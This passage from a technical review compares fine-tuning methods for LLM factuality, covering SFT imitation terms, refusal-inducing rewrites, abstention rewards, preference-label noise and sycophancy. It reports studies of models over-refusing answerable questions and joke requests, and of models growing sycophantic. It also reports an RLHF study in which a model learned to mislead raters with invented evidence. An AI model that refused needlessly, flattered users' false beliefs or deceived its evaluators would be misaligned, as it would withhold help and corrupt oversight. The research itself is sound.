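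FLAME did slightly worse than ordinary SFT on both tests. The most likely reason is the model's size. Llama-2-70B probably wrote fairly accurate demonstrations for itself, while a model with four billion parameters makes up much more, and FLAME trains it to repeat what it made up. Evidence Rewrite's results fit this explanation, since checking the model's claims raised the share of true claims in biographies from 34.0% to 37.8% even without the step that expands the answers. Lin and colleagues also used ten sampled answers to each factual prompt, while Becker and colleagues used one. Using more answers may have made Lin and colleagues' training less dependent on any one made-up claim.

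Recall Rewrite had the highest share of true claims, partly because it refused to write half of the biographies and the ones it attempted were easier. On the 248 people both models wrote about, 49% of claims were true after ordinary SFT and 56% after Recall Rewrite. So of the 20-point improvement on biographies, about 12 points come from skipping harder ones and about 8 from writing more accurately. On WildHalu, where refusals were rarer, more accurate writing accounts for roughly two-thirds of the improvement.

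Refusing was usually the right choice. When the ordinary SFT model wrote the 252 refused biographies, fewer than 40% of the claims were true in 224 of them. Asked about Maja Jager, a Danish archer, it described a Swedish singer who had competed at Eurovision. Across all the biographies, Recall Rewrite cut false claims from about 9,000 to 2,000 and true claims from about 5,100 to 2,600.

### Whether unknown facts or missing refusals are to blame

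The methods differ in several ways, so Becker and colleagues also ran an experiment that varied only the share of known facts. They built three training sets from the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and the same 302 refusals. The claims requiring knowledge were all known to the model in one set, half known in another, and all unknown in the third.

| Known share of the claims | Biographies refused | Share true | WildHalu refused | Share true |
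|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 97 | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 45 | 78.7% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 22 | 79.0% |

This is the best evidence in the study that unfamiliar facts in demonstrations cause false claims. It also shows that refusals in the training data do not work by themselves. The model that trained only on known facts learned to refuse when it knew little, while the others saw the same refusals and rarely used them on biographies. A plausible reason is that a model can learn to refuse when it is unsure only if the demonstrations stop answering at that point. Making half the claims unknown did as much harm as making all of them unknown, so leaving out only some unfamiliar facts may achieve little. (The answers with only known facts were also somewhat longer, which the researchers did not control for.)

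The refusals still matter a great deal. When the researchers allowed only 100 refusals in the training data, 43.9% of Recall Rewrite's claims in biographies were true, no better than UNIT-cut's 45.1%. Recall Rewrite also produced only 2,989 true claims, to UNIT-cut's 5,043. On WildHalu it kept a small lead, 82.8% to 81.2%. A developer who wants the model to attempt most questions therefore has little reason to prefer Recall Rewrite to UNIT-cut, which is simpler.

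### The price in false refusals

UnknownBench measures refusals more directly, because only half of its questions have an answer. The rest ask about things that don't exist or rest on a false assumption. On the part that replaces nouns in real questions with invented ones, Recall Rewrite refused 79% of the unanswerable questions and ordinary SFT refused 51%. But the published precision figures imply that Recall Rewrite also refused 47% of the answerable questions, compared with 24% for ordinary SFT. On the other two parts, Recall Rewrite refused between 22% and 27% of the answerable questions, roughly double the rate for ordinary SFT.

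Some of these refusals withhold useful answers. The Recall Rewrite model refused to describe Lovenox, a drug that prevents blood clots, although the ordinary SFT model made 21 claims about it, all true. It also refused 30 of the 541 prompts in IFEval, a test of following instructions, and most of the 30 were requests for jokes, poems or opinions.

The model learned to refuse requests for jokes because of mistakes in the rewriting. GPT-5 mini turned 114 demonstrations into refusals even though at least three-quarters of the facts in each were within the model's knowledge. More than half of these demonstrations were programming answers. GPT-5 mini even replaced seven demonstrations from which no claim had been removed, including a simple logic puzzle about pizza. Becker and colleagues suggest forbidding refusals when no claim has failed, which would be easy to do.

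The questions are also an imperfect test of what a model knows. One claim was that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. The base model gave the right year in nine of its ten answers but named the wrong city in three, so the claim failed. Nearly a fifth of the removed claims failed because too few answers clearly supported them, even though no answer contradicted them.

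General ability fell slightly, with the average score on TruthfulQA and tests of coding, mathematics and instruction following dropping from 69.8 to 68.9. Rewriting the dataset cost $43.98 in fees. Models differ in the knowledge they contain, so a developer has to repeat the questioning for each new one. At the same price per prompt, UltraFeedback's 60,000 prompts would cost about $760.

Nobody has tested Recall Rewrite followed by preference training. The official versions of OLMo 3 7B suggest that the benefits of the two may overlap. DPO raised that model's refusals on the biographies from 9 to 200 and its share of true claims from 31% to 46%, even though the SFT data had not been rewritten. Recall Rewrite, starting from the same base model, reached 47% true claims with 120 refusals.

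### Penalizing doubtful facts token by token

Another approach keeps the whole demonstration and weakens the training on its doubtful facts. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, first have each sentence scored for how likely it is to be unsupported. A sentence also takes on the risk of any earlier sentence it depends on. They then add to the SFT loss

$$\lambda_{\text{c}}\,\frac{1}{N_{\text{fact}}}\sum_t \alpha_t\,\big[-\log(1-p_t)\big], \qquad \alpha_t = (1-w_t)\ \text{or}\ 0$$

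Here $p_t$ is the probability of the demonstrated token, $N_{\text{fact}}$ is the number of tokens that state facts, and $w_t$ is 1 for a well-supported sentence and 0 for the riskiest. The SFT loss pushes $p_t$ up, and the added loss pushes it down. This penalty applies only if the demonstrated token would still be the model's first choice after its probability was multiplied by $w_t$.

Suppose a third of the tokens state facts, a sentence has $w_t = 0.7$, and the coefficient $\lambda_{\text{c}}$ is 0.1, the best value in the experiments. The two losses then balance when the model gives the demonstrated token a probability of about 92%, whereas SFT alone would push it towards 100%. The penalty doesn't apply to the riskiest facts, because a token can't remain the most likely one after its probability is multiplied by zero.

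PRISM also would not help with the dark matter sentence. Its scores measure whether a claim has support, not whether it is part of the model's knowledge, and the 85% figure is well supported. The method is better suited to demonstrations that may be wrong than to true ones outside the model's knowledge.

Xu and colleagues trained three base models on real users' prompts with answers written by DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. The average of three factual scores rose from 74.0 to 74.5 for Qwen3-4B, from 73.0 to 75.7 for Qwen3-8B and from 71.5 to 72.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. These gains are weak evidence about recall, because two of the scores come from versions of PopQA and TriviaQA that supply five retrieved passages with each question, and the third measures agreement with a given text. On Qwen3-4B, coefficients of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 gave averages of 73.7, 74.5, 73.8 and 74.1, which looks more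 like noise than a trend.

The same experiments included NOVA, which drops whole demonstrations that are unfamiliar to the model. It did about as well as PRISM on the smaller Qwen model but lowered Llama's factual average by more than four points. The drop may have occurred because NOVA removes useful examples along with the unfamiliar facts.

### When imitation removes "I don't know"

The clearest measurement of lost abstentions comes from Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions from CRAG, a factual benchmark, and tested it without documents on CRAG and three other question sets. The table gives averages over all four sets.

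| Training | Correct | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| SFT on the correct answers | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0% |
| SFT, with "I don't know" for unknown questions | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| SFT on the model's own reasoning, with abstentions | 23.8% | 48.4% | 27.8% |
| TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

Imitating correct answers raised the share of false answers by 17.3 points. The share of abstentions fell by 15.9 points, and the share of correct answers fell by 1.4. Every demonstration gave an answer, so a model that always answered had the lowest loss.

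Adding abstentions to the demonstrations solves this but can make the model abstain too often. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and treated the question as unknown if all of them were wrong. When they used "I don't know" as the demonstration for those questions and the bare correct answer for the rest, the model abstained on nearly four-fifths of the test questions. In a separate test on GSM8K, a model trained this way abstained on 91% of the questions. The model abstained much less when it imitated its own chains of reasoning, which ended in either a correct answer or an abstention. This was the only method in the table that gave more correct answers and fewer false ones than the untrained model.

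TruthRL doesn't use demonstrations. It trains with GRPO and gives a correct answer a reward of 1, an abstention 0 and a false answer −1. If one of two sampled answers to a question is an abstention, the abstention becomes more likely when the other answer is false and less likely when it is correct. Ordinary RLVR gives false answers and abstentions the same reward.

Because a false answer now loses a point, the model does best to abstain when its chance of being right is below 50%. This threshold rises to 75% if the reward for abstaining is raised to 0.5, and falls to 25% if the reward is lowered to −0.5. On CRAG with documents, Llama-3.1-8B abstained on 15% of questions with a reward of −0.5, 24% with 0 and 34% with 0.5, while its false answers fell from 27% to 19% and then 16%.

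Wei and colleagues recommend the reward of 0 because it gave the highest truthfulness score, but that score also counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention is worth half as much to the user as a correct answer, the reward of 0.5 scores higher, at 51.6 to 49.2.

### Which text to use

Developers who add the usual imitation term often choose the text to imitate without meaning to, by using the dataset's preferred responses. In a public dataset such as UltraFeedback, these responses come from other models, some of them stronger than the one in training. They are easy to obtain and often more accurate than the model's own answers, and they suit tasks where the prompt contains the facts. When the model has to answer from memory, however, imitating them introduces claims it had not already learned and a style that isn't its own.

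Human answers can have the same problem, but in Lin and colleagues' tests they were slightly better for teaching a model to follow instructions. They are a sensible choice for stories, advice and summaries, which depend less on recall.

For factual questions, the model's own answers are the best starting point, provided something checks them. Xie and colleagues' GSM8K results also favored the model's own correct solutions. Without a check, the model also learns from claims it made up, and the failure of FLAME on Qwen3-4B suggests this matters more for small models. The model's own answers can't teach it to answer questions it always gets wrong, so those questions need an abstention or no demonstration.

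Knowledge-checked rewriting is most useful when a developer already has good demonstrations and wants to keep their style. UNIT-cut suits a general assistant because it reduced false claims with almost no loss of true ones. Recall Rewrite suits uses where a false claim does much more harm than a refusal, but a developer should inspect the refusals it produces before training on them.

The imitated answers do not have to be the preferred ones. A developer can run DPO on an existing preference dataset and apply the imitation term only to checked answers from the model itself. However, no one has published a test of this combination on factual questions.

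## When the preferred answer is wrong

The usual recipe trains the model to imitate whichever answer the raters preferred, which avoids the work of checking answers first. Whether this entrenches the raters' mistakes in the model depends on why they chose the false answer and on how DPO would have changed the model without the imitation.

### Slips, misconceptions and taste

A rater may know the right answer but click on the wrong one. Such slips affect true and false answers alike, so in a large dataset the correct labels on similar pairs outweigh them.

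Hiring more raters doesn't correct a misconception that most of them share. If most people believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, more raters only give a more precise estimate of how common that belief is. Taking a majority vote on each pair makes the error worse, because it discards the labels of the minority who were right.

Raters also choose false answers because they like how those answers are written. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of raters who prefer a confident sentence naming Sydney as Australia's capital to the bare answer "Canberra". A preference for confident, long or flattering answers affects labels on every subject, so the model can learn the style itself and use it on questions that no rater saw.

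Language models that act as raters can have such preferences too. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against an AI judge's grading criteria. They chose values, such as supportiveness, that seemed likely to make the judge favor agreement. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often when the criteria stressed these values than when they played them down.

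A label doesn't show the reason behind it. If a user believes the knuckle myth and a rater prefers the answer that confirms it, the rater may be rewarding agreement or may believe the myth too. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that shared beliefs do more damage when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. (Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.)

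### One mislabeled pair

Suppose a rater means to choose answer A, which says that knuckle cracking is harmless, but clicks on the false answer B. Both answers are 100 tokens long, and the model gives the tokens of B an average probability of 0.5. Let $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, with log-probabilities summed over tokens, and suppose training lowers A's log-probability as much as it raises B's. The push on each token's raw score is the loss's weight times $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability.

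| Average token probability in B | DPO's push | Imitation term's push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.10 |
| 0.55 | 0.006 | 0.09 |
| 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.08 |
| 0.70 | 0.00004 | 0.06 |

DPO's push has almost stopped by the time B's tokens reach a probability of 0.60, because B already leads A by a wide margin. The imitation term still has four-fifths of its initial strength, and it keeps pushing until the model can reproduce the false answer word for word. If the software averages log-probabilities instead of summing them, the imitation term's push is 100 times weaker. It may then have little effect in one epoch, but it still lasts longer than DPO's push.

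For very short answers, by contrast, DPO eventually pushes harder than the imitation term. Suppose the only possible answers are "Yes" and "No", and the false one starts at a probability of 20%. By the time it reaches 99%, DPO's push on the log-odds is still 0.035, while the imitation term's is 0.002. The imitation term's push fades because the answer already has nearly all the probability, but a wider margin still lowers the DPO loss. The objection is therefore strongest for long answers, which stay improbable as whole texts even after the model has come to favor them.

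A model's answer rarely depends on a single preference pair. If raters compare A with B 100 times and mistakenly choose B 10 times, a model trained only to imitate the winners gives B a probability of 10%. DPO, starting from equal probabilities, gives B a probability of less than one in a billion. Its overconfidence helps here because it amounts to taking a majority vote. The combined loss gives B a probability of 0.02% when $\lambda$ is 0.2 and 7% when $\lambda$ is 1, so a moderate imitation term does little harm as long as mistakes are rare and the model sees many similar comparisons.

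### Losses built for random slips

Random labeling errors weaken the preferences DPO learns but don't reverse them unless more than half the labels are wrong. *ROPO* (2024) proves that if a fraction $\eta$ of labels flip at random, a true preference of $P$ becomes $P + (1-2P)\,\eta$ in the trained model. With a fifth of the labels flipped, a 90% preference for the true answer falls to 74%.

Results from experiments with flipped labels are mostly consistent. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), a DPO model beat the comparison model, PaLM 2-L, 83.0% of the time with 10% of labels flipped and 79.6% of the time with 30% flipped. The SFT model won only 47.7% of the time. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) reports a significant drop when the noise rate is high.

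Several losses try to correct for slips. Let $p = \sigma(\beta\Delta_\theta)$ be the probability that the model in training assigns to the observed label, and let $\varepsilon$ be the share of labels that the developer believes to be flipped. DPO's push on a pair is proportional to $1-p$. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) sets out how two variants change it:

$$\text{cDPO: } 1-p-\varepsilon, \qquad\qquad \text{rDPO: } 1-p+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

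With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, cDPO stops pushing when $p$ reaches 0.9 and pushes back beyond that, which limits how far any one label can take the model. rDPO does the opposite, since its push never falls below 0.125. It comes from a loss that subtracts the expected effect of the flipped labels, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* writes out:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w,y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

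rDPO's stronger push is right on average, because 90% of the pairs are labeled correctly and their effect outweighs that of the rest. On any one mislabeled pair, though, rDPO pushes the model harder towards the false answer than DPO does. The more cautious cDPO can also do worse than DPO. In the experiment with PaLM 2-L, with 10% of labels flipped, cDPO's win rate was only 73.4%, almost ten points below DPO's.

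Other methods try to find the bad labels. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes PerpCorrect, which uses a model's perplexity on the two responses in a pair. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the margin $\Delta_\theta$ instead. If the margin goes against a label much more strongly than it does for most pairs, the loss mainly reverses the pair. If the margin is close to average, the loss gives more weight to treating the pair as a tie. Across 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, PLC-DPO beat plain DPO in 60.5% of comparisons on average, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method.

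These results are win rates, which don't measure whether answers are true. PLC-DPO also relies on the model's own judgments, so it can catch an error that conflicts with the rest of the data, but not a misconception repeated throughout the data, because the model will have learned that too. All of these losses change only the preference part of training. If a developer adds the usual imitation term, training still teaches the model to imitate the false answer, even in pairs that PLC-DPO has reversed, unless the developer also swaps the imitated answer.

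### When 70 of 100 raters are wrong

Now suppose no rater chooses by mistake, but 70 of 100 believe the knuckle myth and choose answer B. A model that perfectly imitates the preferred answers gives B a probability of 70%. That matches the share of raters who chose B, so the model is calibrated to the raters, but it is poorly calibrated to the facts. On a set of questions where the popular answer is always wrong, a model that always gave that answer with 70% confidence would never be right, so its ECE would be 0.70.

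Supporters of the term can reply that DPO learns the same error without it. The table shows B's probability after training has minimized the loss, again using summed log-probabilities.

| B's starting probability | $\beta$ | DPO alone | DPO + imitation, $\lambda = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 99.98% | 78% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 98% | 73% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 5% | 29% |

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the reply is correct. As in the example of the capitals, DPO turns a 70% majority for the wrong answer into near certainty, even though this model started out 99% sure of the truth. With the imitation term, the true answer keeps about a quarter of the probability.

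The objection is correct when $\beta$ is 0.5. DPO then stays close to the starting model, which was more accurate than the raters, and gives B a probability of only 5%. The imitation term pulls B towards the raters' 70% whatever its starting probability, and here it makes the false answer almost six times as likely. Stopping DPO early would have much the same effect as a large $\beta$.

The anchoring term does the most damage to a model that already favors the true answer and that preference training alone would have changed only a little. Many current models probably favor the true answer on popular misconceptions, since their training data includes the corrections as well as the myths. If the developer keeps only the majority vote on each pair, the 70% becomes 100%, and the term no longer has any moderating effect.

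### How often raters reward agreement

Nobody seems to have measured what share of preferred answers in ordinary preference data are false, and most of the existing figures are about sycophancy. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2025), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, cite earlier findings that annotators of such data often overlook factual errors even when told to consider them.

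In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data by 23 features, then used those features to predict which response people had preferred. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors. But truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

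They also collected 266 misconceptions and compared persuasive answers that agreed with each one against answers that corrected it. The preference model behind Claude 2 chose the agreeable falsehood over a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the model usually chose it, but on the hardest misconceptions it still picked the falsehood 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to prefer explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because each falsehood was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. For anyone who writes or selects answers for imitation, this means a true answer needs an explanation to win comparisons.

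Newer work suggests that the bias is smaller and less widespread. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how much each response agreed with the user in about 42,000 examples from three human preference datasets. Most often, the preferred response and the alternative tied. The share of examples in which the preferred response was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries. Much of the difference came from cases where the user was right. But when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. *ELEPHANT* (2025) found that preferred answers to requests for personal advice offered more emotional validation but were no more likely to accept the user's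 framing.

A reward model's bias can matter even if it is small on average, once training optimizes for that model's reward. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made the language model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

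They also show that a few very persuasive falsehoods can be enough to make RLHF increase agreement with false beliefs. Suppose 20% of a model's answers agree with a user's false belief and 80% correct it. Every correction has a reward of 1. Nine in ten of the agreeing answers have a reward of 0, but one in ten is persuasive enough to get a reward of 3. Agreement has a lower average reward than correction, and with $\beta = 2$ RLHF reduces it to 17%. With $\beta = 0.5$, the exponential in RLHF's solution gives so much weight to the persuasive answers that agreement rises to 58%.

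Imitating preferred responses would help here. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and compare two answers sampled from the starting model, only 15% of the winning answers agree with the false belief. A term that imitates those winners pulls the model's share of such answers back towards 15%. This counteracts a reward model that overrates rare falsehoods, as long as raters choose the true answer most of the time.

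Imitation does not cure sycophancy in general, though. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, and concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed.

### Learning to convince the raters

Training may also change how well raters can judge answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to check each of a model's answers to questions about long stories. After RLHF with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena data, people approved 9.4 percentage points more of the answers, but the answers were barely more accurate. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 70.2% of the wrong answers after training, up from 46.7%. The model had learned to invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently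 for the wrong choice. If developers collected new preference pairs from such a model, more of the preferred responses would be false, and an imitation term would train the next model to copy them.

The experiment exaggerates the danger. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the stories, so the model being trained could only learn to be convincing. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

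They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study, so their result doesn't show that people would have judged the repaired model's errors correctly. It does suggest that preference training can favor accurate answers only if raters and reward models have access to the facts. The same applies to the preferred answers a developer chooses to imitate.

### Swapping the false winners

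If a developer can tell which answers are false, the simplest repair is to correct the pairs. Chaduvula and colleagues do this in F-DPO (factuality-aware DPO). They had GPT-4o-mini label each response in a public collection of about 80,000 pairs as factual or not, and added false answers written for the purpose. Wherever a false answer had beaten a true one, they swapped the two. They also changed the loss to

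$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_\theta - c\,f)\big)\big]$$

Here $f$ is 1 if the preferred answer is true and the rejected one false, and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is 100. If $\beta$ is 0.1, plain DPO's weight on a pair has fallen to about 5% of its maximum by the time $\Delta_\theta$ reaches 30, while F-DPO's weight on a pair with $f = 1$ is still above 99.9% of its maximum. F-DPO therefore keeps pushing the model towards the true answer for much longer, as an imitation term would, but it requires fact-checking the answers.

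The table gives the share of answers with a factuality score below 5 out of 10, which the researchers count as hallucinated.

| Model | Before training | DPO | DPO, pairs swapped | New loss, pairs not swapped | F-DPO (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 15.0% | 8.2% |
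| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.8% |

Swapping the pairs lowered the hallucination rate in all five models, by two to six points compared with plain DPO. This is the most direct evidence that false winners do harm, because nothing else about the training changed. Plain DPO had made four of the models worse, and swapping brought them back to about where they started or better. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 42.4% to 8.4%, but most of that came from plain DPO and the new loss, and swapping by itself removed only 2.2 points.

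There are reasons to discount the larger gains. GPT-4o-mini both labeled the training data and scored the results, so the models may partly have learned to produce answers it rates highly. In the paper's examples, it gave a factuality score of 1 to an answer that complied with a harmful request and 9 to one that declined, so some of the improvement may be safer behavior rather than truer statements. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate rose from 1.7% before training to 3.0% after F-DPO.

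Swapping also can't help when both answers are false, as they were in 10,000 of the 45,000 pairs in the final dataset. The researchers balanced the categories, and their labeler counted vague answers as false, so this proportion doesn't show how often such pairs occur naturally. DPO can still use those pairs to teach the model which answer is better in other ways, but an imitation term on the preferred responses would train it on 10,000 more false answers. A developer who combines the two methods should leave those pairs out of the imitation term.

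In this study, even fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on answers that had passed the factuality check lowered its accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, from 50.0% to 39.3%. F-DPO alone raised accuracy to 58.5%, and F-DPO after that fine-tuning reached 56.1%. The drop from fine-tuning resembles the damage from correct answers in an unfamiliar style, although here the model imitated the answers before preference training rather than during it.

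Ye and colleagues remove doubtful pairs instead of swapping them. For summaries, they have the model write two similarly worded versions, score both with two automatic measures of factual consistency, and keep the pair only if the measures agree on which is better. Because the wording is similar, style is less likely to decide the winner. But DPO tends to lower the probability of both responses in such pairs. An imitation term on the winners could help, but they trained with DPO alone.

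### Imitating answers that the raters didn't choose

The imitated answer doesn't have to come from the same raters. In the example where 70 raters choose B, with $\beta = 0.1$ and both answers starting at 50%, the term could imitate a fact-checked version of A. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the probability of B would then end at 12%, compared with 99.98% under DPO alone, because the term counteracts the faulty preference instead of reinforcing it. If the term is too weak, it has little effect, and at $\lambda = 0.01$ B would still end at 98%. The checked answers also have to cover the misconceptions in question, or ones similar enough for the model to generalize.

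This protection comes from the independent check, not from the theory of Liu and colleagues, which covers only errors caused by a lack of data.

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) ran the closest experiment, in *Triple Preference Optimization*. Their loss compares a preferred and a rejected response, as DPO does but without a reference model, and also imitates a third, "gold" response to the same prompt. They report that their method is more robust than DPO to noise in the preference labels. In their main comparison, the DPO models had also trained on the gold responses, but in a separate, earlier stage. This suggests that imitating good answers works better during preference training than before it. However, the lack of a reference model could explain some of the advantage, and the gold responses were simply the ones GPT-4 scored highest, which doesn't mean anyone checked their facts.

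A search found no published experiment that injects errors into the labels and also varies the imitation weight. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tries five weights on preferred responses but evaluates them by AlpacaEval score. The claim that the imitation term locks in raters' errors, and most of the defense against that claim, therefore rest on reasoning about how the term works. A useful test would separate randomly flipped labels from labels that reflect a consistent misconception, because by the arithmetic above, the term should matter little for random flips but can either reduce or multiply a misconception, depending on $\beta$ and on how much the starting model already knew.

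## Choosing the weight, the alternatives and the test

A developer deciding whether to add the imitation term should first train with DPO alone and compare the result with the starting model. If the model makes no more false claims than before, abstains about as often and is no more overconfident, there is no loss of honesty to correct, and adding the term can still do harm, as it did to OLMo-7B. When the rejected responses are sampled from the model during training, DPO already works much like SFT on the preferred responses, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* concludes that the quality of the preferred responses then limits what training can achieve. In that case, improving those responses would help more than adding a term that imitates them.

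### Setting the weight

Published weights are hard to compare because their effect depends on $\beta$, on the length of the responses and on whether the software sums or averages log-probabilities. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a weight of 0.2 with $\beta = 0.1$. Meta added the term to preserve the format of answers and to stop preferred responses from losing probability. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* averages the term over tokens and, also with $\beta = 0.1$, uses a weight of 1, chosen from four values between 0.25 and 2. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), on a small model that grades other models' answers, chose 1 over 0.5. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) also averages the term, and reports better results than with plain DPO.

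Weights of this size have little effect when the loss is averaged over tokens. For a 300-token response with $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 1 adds about 7% to DPO's initial gradient on the preferred response, and a weight of 0.2 adds about 1%.

Multiplying a weight for summed log-probabilities by the typical response length gives the corresponding weight for averaged ones, and dividing converts it back. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does this for $\beta$. With a median length of 364.5 tokens, a $\beta$ of 0.05 on summed log-probabilities becomes 18.2 on averaged ones. The same arithmetic works for the imitation weight, so at that length a summed weight of 0.2 corresponds to an averaged weight of 73.

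A published formula may not match the software behind it. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* writes its imitation term as a sum, and reports that with a weight of 0.5 the weighted term was about as large as the DPO loss when training began. DPO's loss always starts at 0.69, so the unweighted imitation loss must have been about 1.4. That is a normal average per token, but for it to be a sum over 300 tokens, the model would already have to give each token a probability of about 99.5%. The software therefore almost certainly averaged the loss over tokens. Anyone can check this on the first batch, since a summed loss on long responses is usually in the hundreds.

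The best weight in that study was 0.03, which makes the term at most about 2% as strong as DPO at the start of training. The term had very little effect, raising the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.3% to 26.1% and leaving the uncorrected rate at 21.9%.

A sensible first sweep is to try weights of 0.2, 1 and 5, assuming averaged log-probabilities, $\beta = 0.1$ and responses of about 300 tokens. The sweep goes as high as 5 because developers have mostly chosen weights by win rate or accuracy, and those weights are probably too weak to protect calibration. In the capitals example, a summed weight of 0.05 still left the model 95% confident when it was right 70% of the time. For a 300-token response, even an averaged weight of 5 is equivalent to a summed weight of 0.017.

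Three curves on held-out preference pairs show whether the weight is about right: the log-probability of the preferred responses, the log-probability of the rejected ones, and preference accuracy (the share of pairs where training has favored the preferred response). If preferred responses keep losing probability, the weight may be too small. The model's answers are then worth checking, because the drop alone doesn't prove harm.

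If the weight is too large, the rejected responses become more probable along with the preferred ones, as they do under SFT alone. Preference accuracy then falls towards 50%, and the model gets worse at following instructions. Im and colleagues saw both signs in their run on Llama. If preferred responses gain probability on the training pairs but lose it on held-out ones, the model is memorizing. Cho and colleagues also expect a risk of memorization when imitation dominates.

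### Before, during or after preference training

*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* has the clearest comparison of imitation before and during preference training. The table shows Llama-2-70B-Chat's accuracy on GSM8K after one round of training on its own solutions.

| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| SFT on the correct solutions | 65.2% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| SFT on the correct solutions, then DPO | 60.3% |
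| DPO + imitation term | 73.1% |
| SFT on the correct solutions, then DPO + imitation term | 73.1% |

Running SFT before DPO did not help, with or without the imitation term. This result may apply only to long worked solutions, since the imitation term made no difference to Baichuan1's short factual answers, although SFT before DPO did not help there either and lowered recall somewhat.

SFT before preference training is still useful for teaching a format. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that without it, their DPO models could not reliably write a chain of reasoning followed by a marked answer, even with added preference pairs about the format.

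For calibration, the better-supported choice is a short SFT stage on labeled answers after preference training, though the size of the benefit varies. *CATTO* (Parikh, Panchal and colleagues, 2026) tested Xiao and colleagues' repair, in the version with an added calibration penalty, on Qwen3-4B after DPO. Average ECE over five datasets fell only from 0.250 to 0.229. The repair may have done so little because these models wrote out their reasoning before choosing a label, which tends to push the label's probability close to 1.

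Temperature scaling takes less work, so developers should try it first. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* that a temperature fitted on one subject often fails on another. They propose instead training the model to make more spread-out predictions while keeping its loss on the correct answers low. A developer can check whether this extra training is necessary by fitting the temperature on one kind of question and measuring ECE on another.

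### Staying close to the starting model

The alternatives to the imitation term serve different purposes. The bound on DPO's margin limits overconfidence on each pair, Im and colleagues' penalty preserves a pair's total probability, and TruthRL's reward preserves abstentions. A stronger KL penalty (a larger $\beta$ in DPO) preserves whatever the starting model already did well on prompts like those in training. It is the right choice when the starting model is more accurate than the raters, as in the example where most raters believed the knuckle myth.

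The penalty gives little protection on other kinds of prompt, such as InstructGPT's reading tests, and it also preserves the starting model's mistakes.

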